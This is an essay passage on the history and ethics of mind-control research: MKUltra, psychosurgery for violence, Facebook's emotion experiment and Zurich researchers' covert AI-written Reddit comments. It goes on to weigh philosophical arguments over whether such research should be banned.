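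In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. This is weak evidence that the help caused the difference, because the researchers randomised the cost of asking but participants decided whether to ask. People who were struggling had more reason to ask and might have done worse anyway.

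The claim that AI is making people worse at critical thinking in general has the least support. It rests largely on surveys in which heavier users of AI report thinking less critically or do worse on a test. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that such surveys do not establish a decline in skill. They measure people only once, and someone who dislikes hard thinking may turn to AI for that reason.

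## How earlier research on controlling people was stopped

In the early 1950s, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) looked for a way to control people's minds, and in the following decades some brain surgeons hoped to cure violence with electrodes. More recently, Facebook altered what its users read to see whether their moods would change, and researchers at the University of Zurich had AI systems argue with people who thought they were debating humans. All four projects provoked public anger. The restrictions that followed mostly concerned consent, money or where the research took place, and scientists could continue studying the same topics.

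### The CIA's MKUltra programme

American officials feared that the Soviet Union and China had found ways to break prisoners' minds. According to the National Security Archive (2026), a research institute that collects declassified documents, the CIA began by looking for a truth serum and then sought to control a person's mind. The Intercept (2026), drawing on a book by the former State Department official John Marks, reports that 25 North Korean prisoners of war became the first test subjects in October 1950. The stated aim was to make a person "do our bidding against his will".

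In a project called Artichoke, interrogators drugged people while pretending to treat them. A CIA memo of March 1954 describes them using hypnosis and "massive" amounts of chemicals on one of the agency's own covert contacts over about twelve hours, supposedly to treat influenza. Sidney Gottlieb, who ran much of the research, found the medical pretence cumbersome and wanted a technique that would work on someone who had no idea that anything was happening. MKUltra, which the CIA's director approved on 13 April 1953, was meant to develop such a technique.

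Much of what is known about the programme comes from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977). It records a hearing and includes an earlier Senate report. Stansfield Turner, then the CIA's director, counted 149 subprojects. Six tested drugs or alcohol on people who did not know it. Another 19 probably tested them on volunteers, but may also have included people who did not know. Eight subprojects involved hypnosis, and others covered electroshock, sleep and magicians' tricks for secretly giving someone a drug. The work involved 80 institutions, including 44 colleges or universities, and most of the 80 did not know the CIA was paying.

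Drug tests usually began with volunteers and moved on to people who did not know they were being drugged. At a federal prison hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, inmates serving sentences for drug offences signed a general consent form, took hallucinogens and received the drug they were addicted to as a reward. Officers of the Bureau of Narcotics, working for the CIA, then secretly gave LSD to people in ordinary settings. The agency argued that laboratory tests could not show how people would react if they did not know they had taken a drug.

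On 19 November 1953 a CIA officer put LSD in a bottle of Cointreau at a meeting of government scientists. Frank Olson, a civilian who worked on biological weapons for the Army, drank some. About twenty minutes later Gottlieb told the group what they had taken. Olson became severely disturbed, and just over a week later he fell to his death from a New York hotel window. The secret tests went on for another ten years.

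The CIA learned very little from the experiments. Senator Edward Kennedy told the hearing that the agents watching the subjects were not qualified observers and could seldom follow anyone beyond the first few hours. John Gittinger, a former CIA psychologist, testified that by about 1962 he and his colleagues had concluded that brainwashing by drugs or some other exotic device did not exist. He said interrogators could change people a great deal, but through isolation and long questioning under stress. His account is an insider's recollection, and nobody can check it against the research files, because Gottlieb had them destroyed in January 1973 on the orders of the departing director, Richard Helms.

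The first effective objection came from inside the CIA. In 1963 a member of the inspector general's staff came across the secret LSD tests during a wider review, and the inspector general's report led the agency to halt them. In the report, the inspector general warned that many medical authorities considered research on manipulating behaviour unethical in itself. Helms argued that the CIA had to keep an "offensive capability" in the field. Other parts of the programme shrank each year and, by the agency's account, ended in the late 1960s.

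The public learned of MKUltra in 1975 through official inquiries, and President Gerald Ford responded with Executive Order 11905 of 18 February 1976. The order (Ford Library Museum, 1976) forbade US foreign intelligence agencies to experiment with drugs on human subjects unless each person consented in writing before a disinterested witness and the experiments followed the guidelines of a new national commission on research ethics. Seven weeks after the order, a CIA memo, *Executive Order Restriction on Drug Experimentation* (1976), described the requirement to follow the commission's guidelines as a problem.

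Ford's order therefore restricted only drug experiments conducted without consent. It did not cover hypnosis or electroshock, although the CIA had studied both. Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12333 of 1981 covers any research on human subjects by an intelligence agency and requires documented consent under the health department's guidelines. Neither order prohibits the agencies from studying how to control behaviour.

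A ban on research into controlling people might not have stopped MKUltra. American judges had already made voluntary consent essential in the Nuremberg Code, which they set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. In 1957 the CIA's own inspector general wrote that the agency must hide its "unethical and illicit activities" from the American public. The lack of an inspector with full access was a bigger problem than the lack of a rule. Managers had exempted the programme from normal internal controls, and the 1957 inspection missed the secret LSD tests altogether.

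The record is still incomplete. Seven boxes of financial papers survived because someone had filed them in the wrong place, and a search prompted by a freedom-of-information request found them in 1977. *CIA declassifying newly discovered MKUltra documents* (Cathell, 2026) reports that Anna Paulina Luna, the congresswoman who chaired a House hearing on MKUltra on 30 June 2026, said the CIA was declassifying newly discovered documents. EIN Presswire's *Luna Opens Hearing on MKULTRA Project Transparency* reproduces her opening remarks, in which she complained that the government had never formally compensated a victim. That is not quite right. Congress paid Olson's family $750,000 in 1976, and the CIA later settled with former patients of a Montreal hospital, though no one went to prison.

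### Brain surgery for violence

In the early 1960s José Delgado, a physiologist at Yale, implanted electrodes in a bull's brain and stopped its charge in a Spanish bullring by pressing a button on a radio transmitter. Delgado believed he had reduced the bull's aggression, but critics replied that the current may simply have forced it to turn aside. In *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969) he looked forward to a "psychocivilized society", though he did not think that electrodes could replace one personality with another.

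The neurosurgeon Vernon Mark and the psychiatrist Frank Ervin wanted to treat people. In a 1967 letter to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, they and the surgeon William Sweet suggested that brain disease might help explain why a few residents of poor districts rioted while most did not. Mark and Ervin's book *Violence and the Brain* (1970) described operations on patients with epilepsy and violent rages. The surgeons used implanted electrodes to find a troublesome spot in the amygdala, which is involved in anger and fear, and then destroyed that spot. Mark and Ervin also hoped for tests that would identify potentially violent people.

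The psychiatrist Peter Breggin led a campaign against this work. He and others feared that governments would come to treat protest, especially by Black Americans, as a symptom of illness. The medical evidence was also thin, because patients who grew calmer might have done so only because the surgery dulled them generally. Some operations on the amygdala increased rage instead.

A planned experiment in Michigan brought the dispute before the Wayne County Circuit Court in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973). Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb, doctors at the Lafayette Clinic in Detroit, had state money to compare surgery on the amygdala with a drug that blocks male hormones. They planned to use 24 men whom the state held as "criminal sexual psychopaths", but found only one suitable for surgery, whom the court called John Doe. He was accused of murdering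 and raping a student nurse, and the state had confined him since 1955 without trying him for it.

Doe signed a detailed consent form, which warned that stimulation through the electrodes might make him want to commit an aggressive or sexual act and that he might not survive the operation. One committee approved the science, and a second, made up of a law professor, a priest and an accountant, approved the consent. But when Rodin told Mark that the Detroit patients did not have epilepsy, Mark answered that the Detroit team had "no ethical right" to operate. Rodin retorted that Mark's book had misled the team.

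Gabe Kaimowitz, a lawyer, heard of the plan and sued. He also alerted the *Detroit Free Press* in January 1973, shortly before surgeons were due to insert the electrodes. The state withdrew the money and the doctors gave up the study, but the judges continued the case because nothing would prevent someone from starting again. They ruled in March that Doe's detention was unconstitutional and later ordered his release. On 10 July 1973 they held that a patient detained against his will cannot validly consent to experimental psychosurgery (brain surgery to change behaviour).

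The judges reasoned that valid consent has to be competent, informed and voluntary. Seventeen years in an institution that made nearly every decision for him had weakened Doe's ability to make this one. Nobody knew enough about the operation's risks and benefits to inform him properly. And he could not choose freely when his release might depend on pleasing the staff. Doe's own conduct gives some support to the last point. In January he had told a member of the consent committee that he would want the surgery even if he were not confined, but he refused it once he was free.

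The doctors' lawyers argued that detained men were able to refuse the operation, because 13 other patients had written to say they did not want it. The court replied that nobody had tried to persuade those 13. This reply is only partly convincing, because men who could refuse unprompted were not wholly under the staff's control. The court's second reason, that uncertainty about an operation makes informed consent impossible, would also apply to free patients, but the judges limited their decision to people in detention.

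The court also gave two constitutional grounds. It reasoned that the First Amendment protects the expression of ideas, so it must also protect a person's power to form them, and that the right to privacy must cover the mind before anything else. On these grounds, the state clearly may not operate on someone by force, but it is less clear why he may not accept an operation he wants. Someone who believes in cognitive liberty could object that the court used Doe's right over his own mind to deny him a decision about it.

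The judges wrote that much research on the brain was necessary, that detained patients could still consent to accepted forms of brain surgery, and that their answer might change once this operation was no longer experimental. Their judgment did not bind other states because it came from a trial court, but a California court considering a new law on consent to psychosurgery called it "instructive and persuasive" in *Aden v. Younger*.

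Meanwhile, prisons were trying to change inmates' behaviour without surgery. One prisoner alleged in a lawsuit that staff at Vacaville in California gave fully conscious men succinylcholine, a drug that paralyses the muscles, as part of "aversion treatment". In April 1973 a federal appeal court ruled that the suit could proceed, because proof of such treatment might show "impermissible tinkering" with the mind.

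By then, Congress and the press were asking who paid for this work. In February 1974 the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration, the federal agency that gave crime-fighting grants to states and cities, announced that it would no longer fund psychosurgery, medical research or behaviour modification of this kind. It said its staff lacked the expertise to assess and supervise such projects. Of the restrictions in these four cases, this came closest to banning a topic, but it applied only to one agency's money, so a hospital with other funding could continue.

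Later that year Congress set up the national commission on research ethics that Ford's order would rely on, and told it to study psychosurgery. Many people expected the commission to recommend a ban. Surgeons were performing several hundred such operations a year in the United States, mostly for illnesses such as severe depression and chronic pain. The commission paid two independent teams to examine patients who had had surgery. More than half had improved significantly, and the teams found no serious neurological or psychological damage attributable to the operations.

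The commission's report of March 1977 therefore recommended strict review of psychosurgery but no ban. The commission also disagreed with the Michigan court about people in detention. It thought a complete ban would deny them a treatment that might help, so it proposed allowing the operation if a national board and a court both approved. Its evidence was limited because nobody had randomly assigned the patients to surgery. Few of them had gone to a surgeon because of violence, so their recovery was weak evidence about Mark and Ervin's proposals. Even so, a ban in 1973 would have stopped an operation that seems to have helped many of the patients who chose it.

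### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. Adam Kramer, a Facebook employee, wanted to know whether emotions spread online through text alone. He and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014.

A computer program classed a friend's post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a list. Facebook then hid some of the positive posts from some users and some of the negative posts from others. Any given emotional post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. For control groups, Facebook hid a similar number of posts at random.

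People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects. The largest difference was about 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to notice in any one person. The researchers argued that across Facebook's whole membership it could still alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. But they counted words rather than measuring feelings, and someone whose friends sound gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact.

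The published article claimed that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. Journalists soon found that the policy had not mentioned research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. Informed consent normally means agreeing to a particular experiment, and few people would think that clicking through general terms amounts to that.

No ethics board had examined the study beforehand. American rules on human subjects apply mainly to research with federal money and to institutions that have promised to follow them, and neither condition applied to Facebook. Cornell University, where Hancock taught, decided that its board did not need to review the project because Facebook had collected the data. The journal did not retract the article, but in July 2014 it attached an expression of concern saying that the company's methods might not have fully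 respected informed consent or the chance to opt out.

Some ethicists defended the experiment. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, argued that a review board could lawfully have waived full consent, because the risk was small and telling people in advance would have spoiled the result. Facebook also adjusted its feed constantly for commercial reasons without measuring the effect on users' moods, so on this view it is odd to object only when the company studies that effect and publishes it. The defence is weaker for people who were already severely depressed than for the average user, and Facebook had not tried to exclude them.

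In October 2014 Facebook announced closer internal review of research on sensitive subjects, including emotions. It did not promise to ask for consent. No new law followed, and the company remained free to arrange its feed to affect people's moods. A firm that wanted to avoid another scandal could stop publishing, and outsiders would then know less about its influence.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

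On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". Researchers at the University of Zurich saw deltas as a way to measure persuasion outside the laboratory. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI models to write more than 1,700 comments and posted them from accounts that appeared to belong to people.

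The researchers compared three kinds of reply. The first came from a model that saw only the post. For the second, another model guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier messages so that the reply could be tailored to the poster. The third came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. Some accounts used invented personal histories, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

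According to the team's unpublished draft, which other scientists have not reviewed, the personalised replies earned deltas about 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and those in the forum's own style 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. If the figures are right, personal details added little, as in the later experiments with consenting adults. The comparison with humans is rough because ordinary users write many quick remarks that are hardly meant to persuade, and the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI repliers. A made-up experience of rape may also have persuaded readers when the argument alone would not have.

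The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators informed the users on 26 April 2025. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. The team replied that disclosure would have made the experiment impossible, that a person had checked each comment for harm before posting it, and that society needed to know how well AI could manipulate people. The moderators answered that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on users. That method avoids the deception, though people hired to judge the arguments may respond differently from someone defending her own opinion.

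An ethics committee had looked at the plan in advance. It called the project exceptionally challenging and gave the team non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and to obey the platform's rules. Committees had also considered the Detroit experiment beforehand, and no one raised the alarm until an outsider complained.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block publication, saying the findings mattered and the risks had been small. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and said the company would make formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university announced stricter review, including consulting online communities before any similar study.

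Research on AI persuasion continued with consenting volunteers. The moderators had wanted to prevent the team from benefiting from the deception and to discourage imitators, and withholding the article may do both. The results were already known, however, because a draft was circulating and the press had reported its main figures. People who want to use AI for covert persuasion can therefore read the claim that it works, but there is still no peer-reviewed account to help scientists judge whether the claim is true.

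## The argument that research into controlling minds should be prohibited

After each of these scandals, scientists could go on studying how to control people's minds. Someone who wants to close the subject altogether needs an argument that goes beyond consent. It could run as follows:

1. Control over one's own mind underlies a person's other freedoms and her responsibility for what she does.
2. Some interventions take that control away.
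3. Research that makes these interventions possible wrongs people or exposes them to a grave risk.
4. Milder safeguards, such as consent rules or a ban on use, cannot prevent the wrong or the risk.
5. Governments should therefore prohibit the research.

Many ethicists and lawyers accept the first two premises in some form, but they mostly want a right against having one's mind altered, or a penalty for altering someone else's. They seldom call for a ban on research.

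### Control of the mind and other freedoms

In 1937 Benjamin Cardozo, a justice of the US Supreme Court, called freedom of thought "the matrix, the indispensable condition" of nearly every other freedom. *On Neurorights* (Ienca, 2021) places the modern idea of cognitive liberty in this tradition. Wrye Sententia, who helped develop the idea in the early 2000s, thought that nearly every other freedom depends on control over one's own consciousness and brain chemistry. If somebody else controls what a person believes, a free press does little for her, and her vote does not record her own choice.

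*Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) proposes four new human rights, including cognitive liberty and mental integrity. It begins with John Milton's *Comus*, a 1634 play in which a noblewoman bound to a chair by a sorcerer tells him that he cannot touch the freedom of her mind. Ienca and Andorno fear that neurotechnology will let people interfere with that freedom.

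Crutchfield, in *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying*, replies that outside influences have always affected people's minds. He cites experiments in which people who had just found money were more willing to help a stranger, and people who heard loud noise were less willing. Some of his evidence is weak, including Philip Zimbardo's much-criticised prison simulation, but his general point still holds. If other freedoms required complete control over one's mind, nobody would ever have been free. The premise is more believable if it means that people need only enough control to weigh their reasons and act on them. Supporters of a ban would then have to show that an intervention pushes people below that level, not just that it slightly shifts their answers to moral dilemmas.

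Cognitive liberty is also a reason to oppose a ban, because it includes the right to alter one's own mind. González Romero (2023), in *Cognitive liberty and the psychedelic humanities*, argues that drug prohibition has violated this right for decades and held back research on substances such as LSD and psilocybin. He quotes two commandments that the psychologist Timothy Leary wrote long before the term "cognitive liberty" existed: do not alter the consciousness of others, and do not prevent others from altering their own. A research ban might help enforce the first commandment, but it would also deny people drugs and devices they might have chosen for themselves. Ienca and Andorno avoid this conflict by considering only the right to refuse, but a legislator would have to address it.

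### What manipulation takes away

The claim about responsibility is harder to defend. The philosopher Derk Pereboom examines it through four stories about a man, Plum, who kills a woman, White, for his own gain. In the first, neuroscientists use a radio-like device to make Plum's reasoning selfish just before he decides. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, then left him alone. In the third, his family and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he grew up normally in a world where earlier events determine everything. In every story, Plum endorses his own wish to kill White, and he would have held back if he had seen strong enough reasons to. He therefore meets the conditions that compatibilists commonly set for a free choice.

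Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists press the buttons. He finds no morally important difference between each story and the next, so he concludes that nobody in a deterministic world is responsible in the sense of deserving blame. Some compatibilists answer that there is a difference, for instance that Plum's selfishness results from another person's plan. Michael McKenna reasons in the opposite direction, arguing that Plum may well be responsible if he grew up normally, so he may also be responsible when neuroscientists manipulate him this subtly.

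This dispute is a problem for anyone who wants to ban the research on the grounds that manipulation destroys responsibility. Plum had no such responsibility to lose if Pereboom is right and the world is deterministic, and he may still have it if McKenna is right. Manipulation takes it away only if control by another person makes the difference. In that case, a sufficiently harsh upbringing might also take it away, yet hardly anyone would ban research into how parents shape their children.

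Whichever view is correct, the neuroscientists wrong Plum by using him to carry out a killing. Borbón (2024), in *Free will, quarantines, and moral enhancements*, denies that people have free will but still wants dignity, cognitive liberty and informed consent to limit what anyone may do to another person's brain. He values beings who feel, think and suffer, whether or not their will is free. He also quotes Pereboom, who thinks that people without free will keep their dignity and are owed a respect that rules out some kinds of manipulation. The freedom Borbón wants to protect is only the absence of outside constraint and a basic ability to direct oneself.

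Consent is a better foundation for the argument than responsibility, but it supports a narrower prohibition. A rule based on consent forbids altering people against their will but allows willing volunteers to take part in experiments.

### Brain interventions and ordinary influence

Some lawyers identify the interventions that take control away by how they reach the mind. The legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed a right to mental self-determination, which would protect people from manipulation and from severe interference by the state or anyone else (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021). They are more suspicious of direct interventions than of indirect ones. In *Why Means Matter*, Bublitz defines an indirect intervention as a stimulus that a person perceives through her senses, and a direct one as an influence that reaches her brain by another route. She can look away from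 an advertisement or dispute its claims, but she has no such defence against a drug that someone has slipped into her coffee.

The philosopher Neil Levy rejects this approach. According to his parity principle, the means of changing a mind matter morally only because of their effect on the person. A brain implant is therefore no worse than a change in someone's surroundings that affects her in the same way.

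Levy partly relies on the extended mind thesis, the claim that a person's mind can include things outside her skull. Danaher, in *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*, gives the well-known example of Otto, who has a poor memory and looks up where he needs to go in a notebook, and Inga, who remembers. If the notebook does for Otto what Inga's brain does for her, it may count as part of his mind. Levy, in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, concludes that interventions in the brain are not especially problematic just because they are internal. Buller (2025), in *Mental Integrity, Neurotechnology, and Extended Mind Thesis*, finds that much of the alarm about neurotechnology assumes they are.

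The extended mind thesis is controversial, and *Against Strong Ethical Parity* denies that theories of this kind support the parity principle. But Levy has a simpler reply to Bublitz and Merkel. An influence that passes through the senses can damage a person's control as badly as a direct one and leave her with attitudes that are just as foreign to her, while some direct interventions are harmless. Levy adds that indirect influences currently threaten autonomy more often and more deeply than direct ones, so directness is not even a useful warning sign.

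The measured effects of brain stimulation and persuasive AI fit this last claim. A ban limited to direct interventions would not cover research on persuasive AI, because the AI works through words. But a legislator who accepted the parity principle would have to treat research on advertising or psychotherapy the same way as equally effective brain research.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Levy can agree that a secret drug is worse than an advertisement if the drug leaves the person less able to resist, because that is a difference in effect. How an influence reaches the mind is then evidence, though sometimes misleading, of how much control the person keeps.

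Danaher agrees with Levy's critics that the means of moral enhancement can matter, but he prefers internal means, such as treatments that increase empathy or reduce prejudice. These could leave a person to think through a moral question herself, whereas someone who follows a phone app's advice may stop thinking about it. He worries that reliance on algorithms already threatens the legitimacy of political decisions, so he wants research on internal moral enhancement to have priority. However, he assumes that the treatments would work, and the disappointing trials of oxytocin give little reason to expect effective ones soon.

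In *Protecting Minds*, Thomas Douglas argues for a right against having one's mental states changed, by any route, through processes that are insensitive to the reasons for or against the change. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) specifies that the change must be significant. Brain interventions without consent are the clearest violations, but subliminal images can also count, as can loot boxes, the randomised prizes in computer games that condition players to keep playing. This test handles the drugged coffee and the loot box better than a distinction between routes does. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that overwhelms someone with claims, because she is responding to reasons, even if some of them are false.

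Ienca and Andorno define a threat to mental integrity more narrowly. By their definition, an act is a threat only if it directly accesses and manipulates a person's neural signals, lacks her informed consent, and harms her physically or psychologically. An attacker who overrode the signals from a brain-computer interface and took over the user's electric wheelchair could meet all three conditions. Persuasive AI would not, because it does not act on neural signals directly. A secret brain treatment that made a person kinder without harming her would also fall outside the definition, although many people would strongly object to it.

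### Protecting one mind by restricting others

Crutchfield doubts that anyone can separate wrongful influence on minds from the ordinary kind. He imagines a neighbour who cooks strong-smelling food with the windows open, so that tiny particles drift into the house next door. A strict rule against intrusion would stop the neighbour from using his own kitchen. Philosophers call this problem hog-tying, which means protecting one person's liberty so strictly that other people cannot use theirs. Crutchfield argues that a strict rule against intrusion into minds would have the same effect, because people constantly change one another's thoughts without permission. He considers ways to distinguish the two kinds of influence and finds counterexamples to them.

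| Proposed sign of wrongful influence | Crutchfield's counterexample |
|---|---|
| It bypasses reason | The wording of a choice often does this |
| It uses trickery | Openly forcing a brain treatment on prisoners involves none |
| It uses pressure | Secret moral enhancement involves none |
| It avoids the senses | A pill stimulates the mouth |
| Someone intends it | Authors and picture framers intend to influence people |
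| It has a large effect | Wording can lead people to reject a public health measure |
| Nobody can reverse it | A cheated person may stay mistrustful for life, while an enhancer may wear off |

These counterexamples are weaker than Crutchfield supposes. He tests the signs separately, but a law could combine them. A rule against significant changes made by either trickery or force would cover the prisoners and the secret enhancement. The pill is a poor counterexample because it changes the mind through the bloodstream, not through its taste. Many laws also have borderline cases, which judges settle one by one.

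Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel make a related objection to a right to mental integrity. They think that it would demand too much, since people are generally free to influence one another, and that more familiar rights already provide the protection it would offer. Aas, in *In defence of mental integrity*, thinks answering them helps clarify what a defender of the right would have to prove.

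Crutchfield himself relies on the familiar right to bodily integrity. He would condemn a dictatorship for violating it if the regime drugged the water supply to make people obedient. He also allows for a right not to have one's thoughts read and a freedom to use neurotechnology on oneself. Bodily integrity protects people from drugs and electrodes, but not from subliminal images or a deceptive chatbot. His objection is strongest against a broadly worded ban, because a statute against studying "ways of influencing thought" would cover psychotherapy and the teaching of reading.

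### From wrongful use to prohibited research

Even if controlling another person's mind is a serious wrong, it does not follow that studying how to do it is wrong. People do not consider toxicologists accomplices to murder for studying poisons. Bublitz and Merkel proposed a new criminal offence of severely interfering with someone else's mind, which would punish the person who interferes. To justify punishing scientists too, supporters of a ban need a further premise, such as that the research is wrong in itself, or that it makes wrongful use so likely and so hard to stop later that the government has to act before anyone has the knowledge.

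Some research is plainly wrong in itself, as the CIA's secret LSD tests were. But consent rules already forbid such experiments, while allowing experiments on willing volunteers.

The philosopher Hans Jonas gives a reason to worry about the volunteers too. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), he discusses drugs that would make schoolchildren want to learn and electrodes that would calm aggression or produce contentment. He argues that each deals with a human problem by bypassing the person, which takes away some of people's dignity and brings them closer to being programmed systems, even if they consent and suffer no side effects. He also expected doctors to begin by relieving patients' suffering and move on to sparing society the trouble of difficult people.

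The Detroit doctors' plan to operate on a detained man without epilepsy gives some support to that last fear. Jonas's wider objection is less convincing. Electrodes that relieve a patient's compulsions are also an impersonal mechanism, yet they may make her better able to direct her own life. His objection is more persuasive against giving drugs to a whole class of bored schoolchildren, but the fault there is in how the school uses the drug.

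In a 1976 essay on the freedom of inquiry, Jonas also observed that people had traditionally defended science as a form of thought, which harms nobody. But modern scientists learn by doing things to the world, so they cannot claim the complete freedom that thought deserves. This is a good reason to let society regulate experiments, but a government would need other reasons to decide which ones to forbid.

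The case for a ban therefore depends mainly on risk. Ienca and Andorno describe an experiment in which scientists used light to erase and then restore an animal's memory. Doctors might one day use such a method to treat post-traumatic stress, and a criminal might use it to make a victim forget the criminal's face. Supporters of a ban would have to show that such misuse is likely and harmful enough to outweigh the lost treatment. They would also have to show that a ban would stop criminals as well as doctors. MKUltra went on in defiance of existing rules, which gives some reason to doubt this. If only law-abiding scientists stopped their research, the public would know less about detecting manipulation and might be no safer from it.

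Whether safeguards short of a ban would be enough depends on the method. A surgeon can hardly implant an electrode unnoticed, so licences, consent rules and punishment for misuse have a good chance of working. Chinese officials seem to have reached a similar judgment, though they could be mistaken. Zhai Xiaomei, a member of China's national ethics committee, warned that altering cognition or behaviour might threaten free will, personal identity and mental integrity. Wang and Liu (2025) report in *Ethical Innovation in Neurotechnology* that the science ministry responded with a guideline containing seven ethical requirements but did not ban the research.

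Safeguards are weaker against a method that is cheap, effective and undetectable, because its victims would not know to complain and the police would find no trace. The argument for stopping research early is strongest for such methods, and covert AI persuasion of the kind tried in the Zurich experiment comes closest to being one. But much of the knowledge needed for AI persuasion is already public. Bans that aim to keep a method from existing generally face this problem, because there is little evidence of danger to justify a ban until the method works, and by then nobody can withdraw the knowledge.

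### Moral enhancement

In a 2008 article and their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu also begin from the risk of catastrophe, but they conclude that scientists should do more research on changing minds. They argue that it is easier to do great harm than great good, and that technology keeps reducing the number of people needed to cause such harm. A single malicious person with an engineered virus might kill millions. They also argue that human morality evolved in small groups, so people care most about those close to them and about the near future, and feel little difference between a hundred distant victims and a million. In their view, moral education has been too slow to correct this.

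Persson and Savulescu therefore want scientists to look for drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They think there would be strong reasons to make any safe and effective treatments compulsory, because the people who most need them would be the least likely to volunteer. They also warn that cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so bring new weapons sooner, which they count as a reason against it unless moral enhancement goes with it.

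Jonas advised people to give a bad forecast more weight than a good one when the future of humanity is at stake. His advice cannot settle whether to prohibit research on moral enhancement, because there is a bad forecast on each side. The research might give a dictator a means of control, but neglecting it might leave a future mass murderer unchanged.

Persson and Savulescu have not shown that moral enhancement would prevent the catastrophe they fear. A drug that made most people slightly kinder would do little about the few who want to kill millions. More altruism might make some attackers worse, since people also kill out of devotion to their own group. Modest research into whether any such treatment works is easier to defend than a programme to impose one.

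John Harris, a philosopher who supports many other kinds of enhancement, objects that moral enhancement would remove the freedom to do wrong. He cites Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God describes making humans able to stand but free to fall. Harris argues that someone who cannot fall shows no virtue by standing. He also doubts that emotions are the right target. A drug that suppressed violent impulses might stop a murderer, but it might also stop someone from fighting off a man attacking a child. Harris would prefer to improve people's reasoning, so that they can work out what they should do in a given situation.

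Persson and Savulescu reply that kind people are no less free than cruel ones. Someone who would never consider torturing an animal has not lost her freedom, and a treatment that gave others the same sympathy would leave them acting for reasons, as she does. This is a good answer for a treatment that strengthens a motive, but it does not work for one that blocks an act.

In another article from 2012, Savulescu and Persson took up that harder case with a thought experiment. The God Machine is a powerful computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can alter them within nanoseconds. It allows minor lies and cheating. But when a man intends to murder and is certain to act on it, the machine changes his intention, and he believes he changed his own mind. They accept that he has lost the freedom to murder and that the machine has not made him a better person. They consider the loss worth bearing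 because freedom is only one value among others. They also argue that someone who chose to connect himself to the machine would keep his autonomy, much as a drinker does when he hands a friend his car keys.

Societies already restrict the freedom to murder by threatening prison, which gives people a reason not to kill but leaves the decision to them. The God Machine secretly makes the decision for them. In the story, the machine also never makes a mistake and nobody misuses it. Anyone able to rewrite murderous intentions could use the same equipment to rewrite political ones. A person could therefore believe that a perfect God Machine would improve the world and still want to stop engineers from trying to build one.

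In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in German in 2001, Jürgen Habermas worries about parents choosing a child's genes to give her certain talents. A child can argue with her upbringing and later reject it, but she cannot do the same with genes her parents chose before she was born. Habermas fears that she would struggle to see herself as the sole author of her life. He also thinks that she and her parents could not regard each other as equals in the usual way, because they designed her and she could never design them. He makes an exception for preventing serious disease, since parents can reasonably assume that the child would agree.

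Habermas's critics point out that nobody chooses her own genes, whether they come from chance or from her parents' plans. Early upbringing can also be very hard to undo. Habermas has to reply that another person's choice makes a moral difference, and some compatibilists explain what is wrong in Plum's case in the same way. His argument applies best to permanent changes made before someone can have a say. It gives much less reason to restrict research on devices for adults, who can decide for themselves and usually have a device switched off if they want.

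Crutchfield extends the case for compulsory enhancement in a 2019 article and his 2021 book *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good*, arguing that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, the government should administer it secretly. He regards such a programme as a public health measure. He thinks an open programme would have to force or punish people who refused, whereas a secret one would treat everyone alike and let them get on with their lives.

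Secrecy would also prevent citizens from voting against the treatment and doctors from recognising its side effects. Crutchfield's proposal is also in tension with his example of the obedience drug. He condemns that drug for violating bodily integrity, but a moral enhancer secretly added to the water would violate it just as much. He would have to say that the enhancer's good purpose outweighs the violation, and nobody outside the programme could check that purpose. Someone who finds secret dosing intolerable can also reverse his reasoning and conclude that moral enhancement should never be compulsory. For supporters of a research ban, his proposal is a small piece of evidence that a working enhancer might not remain voluntary.

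### What consent can settle

Much of this dispute would disappear if people took moral enhancers only by choice. Borbón thinks that forcing someone to have a brain stimulator implanted would be cruel and degrading. But he accepts treatment for offenders who agree to it, and he would let the state offer incentives. John Doe changed his mind once he was free, which shows why incentives need care. A prisoner who can go home ten years early if he accepts an implant may feel that he has no real choice.

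Free and informed consent resolves many ethical objections and distinguishes a treatment from an assault. A volunteer who lets a researcher stimulate her brain for an afternoon, knowing what the pulses may do, is exercising control over her own mind. Someone who values that control has a reason to let her take part.

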